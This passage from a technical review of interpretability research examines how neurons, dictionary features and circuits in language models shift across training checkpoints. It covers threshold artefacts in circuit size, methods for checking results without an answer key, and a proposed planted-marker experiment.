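In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) found even more turnover among neurons. The model, OpenCoder-1.5B, was trained mainly to write code, and 35 checkpoints cover its training from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens. Wilam studied 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword "for". A construct's carriers are the 5% of neurons that respond most strongly to it relative to the same word outside that role, such as in a comment.

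The study has a good baseline for noise. Wilam wrote two sets of prompts to the same design and identified the carriers with each. At a single checkpoint, the two sets of carriers overlapped by 84%, so 16% turnover can occur even when the network has not changed. For checkpoints 20,000 to 30,000 steps apart, turnover exceeded this baseline by 40 percentage points after the first 4% of training and by 30 points near the end.

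For 16 constructs, the grammar restricts the next token at certain positions, such as the colon at the end of a "for" line. The model's loss at these positions reached its floor within the first 4% of training, but the model came to depend more on the neurons that were carriers at the time. At 4 billion tokens, removing these neurons raised the loss by 0.06 nats more than removing random neurons did. The difference was 0.25 nats at 84 billion tokens and 0.40 at the end of training. When Wilam removed the 84-billion-token carriers from the final model, the effect was not clearly different from that of removing random neurons.

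Relocation is the most plausible reading. Of the neurons that stopped being carriers of a construct, 57% returned later, compared with 17% of matched neurons that were outside the set at the same time. The set as a whole never returned. Wilam's best-supported explanation is that training moves among many equivalent implementations of the same function, but no experiment tested the algorithm. Wilam chose the carriers by what they respond to, so it is unclear what the rest of the network does with their activations.

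Wilam also ran a partial test with known answers by inserting artificial settling points into the measured turnover curves. The dating rule found about 99% of the abrupt ones inserted between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. It found nearly all the gradual ones inserted at up to 500 billion tokens, but none of those inserted at 1 trillion or later. It raised no false alarms in 338 unaltered curves. These results are strong evidence that the carriers did not settle abruptly between 84 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. However, the test checks only the rule that interprets the curves, not the measurements behind them, because the network and its training stayed the same.

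In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used two numbers to try to separate movement from other changes during fine-tuning of two larger models. Circuit distance adds up how much the causal effect of each connection has changed. Circuit stability is the rank correlation between circuits found on two random samples of the data at one checkpoint. They interpret a large distance with high stability as a settled mechanism moving to new components. But the two numbers can't distinguish relocation from replacement, because a network that had replaced sorting with counting could also show a large distance, and high stability once counting had settled.

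### Reusing a dictionary in a small and a larger model

A researcher could train a dictionary at an early checkpoint and apply it unchanged to a later checkpoint, which would avoid the need to match separate dictionaries. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tried this on a two-layer transformer that checks brackets and on one layer of a Pythia model with about 70 million parameters.

The score is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average activation scores 0. McCann also fitted a rotation between the two checkpoints' activations on the same inputs, undid the rotation, and applied the dictionary again.

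| | Bracket model | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 104,448 | about 70 million |
| Training steps compared | 30,000 and 58,000 | 3,000 and 143,000 |
| Dictionary reused unchanged | 0.90 to 0.95 | −0.86 |
| Dictionary reused after rotation | 0.98 to 0.999 | 0.73 |

A score of −0.86 means that the error was 1.86 times the variance, so guessing the average would have been much more accurate. Someone who had tried the method only on the bracket model would have thought it safe to reuse a dictionary, which was badly wrong for *Pythia*.

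Size may not be the reason. The bracket comparison covers roughly the second half of training, while the *Pythia* comparison runs from the first 2% to the end and so includes the early period, when most of the reorganisation in the other *Pythia* studies occurred. A fair comparison of scale would cover the same part of training in both models and preferably use several sizes of the same architecture.

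McCann's other results cast doubt on reading the 0.73 as evidence that most features survived and merely rotated. In the bracket model, a dictionary reconstructed random noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98 when the noise had the same averages and correlations as real activations but contained none of the model's features. Between *Pythia* models trained from different seeds, rotation restored the score to between 0.85 and 0.99, but the average correlation between a latent's activity in the two models was only 0.25 to 0.44. Aligning the main directions of variation may be enough for a good reconstruction.

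A reused dictionary may fail only because the network's activations have rotated, and the features may have changed even if the dictionary works again after a rotation. Comparing the inputs on which each latent is active, as Stecher and colleagues did, is a better test of whether a feature is the same.

### How a threshold creates an apparent transition

Circuits raise a further difficulty because researchers usually use a cutoff to decide which components belong to a circuit. He and colleagues, for example, use interchange interventions, which replace the activations of a set of components with their activations on a second input. They call the set sufficient if the swap changes the answer to the one that fits the second input in more than a set share of cases, such as 90%. They define the circuit's size as the number of components in the smallest sufficient set.

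He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to determine whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 were perfectly accurate. With a threshold of 90%, ten networks had a circuit of two hidden units, nineteen had one of three and one had one of four. These sizes are exact because each network has only six hidden units, so the researchers could test every set of units.

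They also examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m that differed only in their random seed. At the end of training, all ten identified the right person in at least 91% of sentences about someone receiving something. A single attention head was sufficient in two runs, two were needed in four runs, and three were needed in three runs. In the last run, the smallest sufficient set they found had five heads.

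Circuit size also changed within runs. The size of the smallest sufficient set of heads found changed in 106 of 161 comparisons between successive checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two percentage points. The comparisons covered four tasks and thresholds of 80%, 90% and 95%. In 33 of the 106, the change is certain, because one head was sufficient at one checkpoint and no single head was at the other. The other 73 depend on a search through larger sets, which could have missed a smaller sufficient set.

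A size can change when almost nothing else does. Suppose the success rates at two checkpoints are as follows:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Best single head | 91% | 89% |
| Best pair of heads | 96% | 96% |
| Circuit size with a threshold of 90% | 1 | 2 |
| Circuit size with a threshold of 85% | 1 | 1 |

With the first threshold, a drop of two percentage points doubles the measured size of the circuit. The size would stay at 2 even if the best head then fell from 89% to 30%. When a transition appears to happen therefore depends on the threshold the researcher chose, and the jump in size is a poor measure of how much the network changed.

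Small samples of prompts make this worse. He et al. examined claims that one head fewer would be enough, all false for the sets they tested. Estimates from 100 prompts led them to accept these claims 12% of the time, and 38% of the time when the true success rate was within two points of the threshold. More prompts help, but the number needed grows with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold, so a set one point away takes about four times as many interventions as a set two points away.

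However, thresholds do not explain every change. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, the success rate of the best single head fell from 93% to 29% after step 20,000, a large drop by any threshold, while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%. This shows that the answer came to depend on more heads, but not that the model computed it differently, because the swaps only identify which heads carry the answer.

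A simple remedy is to plot the success rate of the best set of each size instead of the circuit size. If a study needs a cutoff, researchers can check whether the result holds under a different one. In Xu's study, the overlap between early and late induction heads stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 for cutoffs from 30 to 100 times the baseline. Wilam tried six cutoffs and found no construct whose carriers settled under any of them.

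### Checks that need no answer key

Some sources of error can be ruled out even when nobody knows the right answer:

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model again from other seeds | A pattern peculiar to one run | An error the method makes in every run |
| Train two dictionaries on one checkpoint | New or lost features that come from dictionary training | Features that both dictionaries miss |
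| Compare one checkpoint with itself on new inputs, and neighbouring checkpoints at equal distances | Sampling noise, and jumps caused by uneven spacing | Whether the remaining change affects the mechanism |
| Intervene on the activations | Changes in information the model does not use | Which algorithm it runs, unless the intervention tests for one |
| Plant a marker change in the run | A method too weak to detect that marker | Whether ordinary changes are as easy to find |

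Someone who studied only one of the ten runs by He and colleagues might have concluded that this size of model uses one head for the task, or five, depending on the seed. But every run showed turnover, with the circuit's size changing at least once.

Checking dictionaries against each other would take little extra work in some cases. Bayazit and colleagues already have crosscoders from three seeds. They could take the features that seem specific to one checkpoint in one crosscoder and count how many have counterparts in the other two that are specific to the same checkpoint.

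Two measurement errors produced convincing but false results in Wilam's first analysis. Twelve constructs seemed to settle at about 1.5 trillion tokens because the checkpoints were unevenly spaced. Carriers differ more between checkpoints that are further apart, and the last checkpoints had closer neighbours because training ended. On a branch with a falling learning rate, all 169 constructs seemed to settle at the first checkpoint, because the branch was so short that nearly all the values were already past the threshold when it began. Wilam corrected the rule to require that different spacings agree and that the values cross the threshold within the data.

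Of these checks, only interventions can distinguish relocation from replacement, and only if the researcher has a specific algorithm in mind. For induction, the researcher could look for the activation that holds the position of the previous A and replace it with one that points to a different position. If the swap changes the prediction as expected at both checkpoints, but in different heads, the algorithm has moved. If the swap works at the earlier checkpoint but nowhere at the later one, another algorithm may have replaced it, or the researcher may have looked in the wrong places. Researchers could use congruity to compare checkpoints without specifying an algorithm, but for *Pythia* and GPT-2, Sun and Toneva have applied it only to the finished models.

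Parts of a network can also be moved between checkpoints. Wilam reports that Dahiya and Blondin moved an attention head from a late *Pythia* checkpoint into an early one and recovered 35% to 68% of the later improvement on a task. This is direct evidence of what the head contributed, but it does not show when the change happened.

### Planting a marker in a real training run

A marker is a known change that researchers add to an otherwise ordinary run to test whether their method detects it. The easiest marker is a relocation. As in the sorting testbed, researchers swap two attention heads in the same layer, this time in a *Pythia* checkpoint. A tracking method should report that the two heads moved and report no other change.

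Creating a marker in which one mechanism replaces another requires further training. The following design is a proposal, and no study that tracks mechanisms during pretraining appears to have published such a test. The researcher continues pretraining from a released checkpoint and mixes in a few documents about invented names. Each document states a name's code, such as "Velm has code 7", and later includes a question about it. The model can answer by copying the number from earlier in the document.

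From a chosen step on, some of the documents state a wrong code at the start, but the correct answer at the end is still 7. Copying now fails in those documents, and the model has to recall the code from memory. The two mechanisms give the same answer if a document states the right code, but not if it states a wrong one:

| Code stated in the document | Answer by copying | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|
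| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 |

The researcher tests every checkpoint on documents with wrong codes to find when the change happens, but gives the tracking method only documents with the right code. The model's answers on the documents with the right code should stay the same across checkpoints, so the method can't succeed by comparing outputs. The tests with wrong codes will also show if the model memorises the codes too early or never stops copying.

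A second branch from the same checkpoint should receive the same number of documents about invented names, but always with the right code. Alarms that occur in both branches reflect the new text or ordinary drift. Lowering the share of documents with wrong codes would make the marker harder to find.
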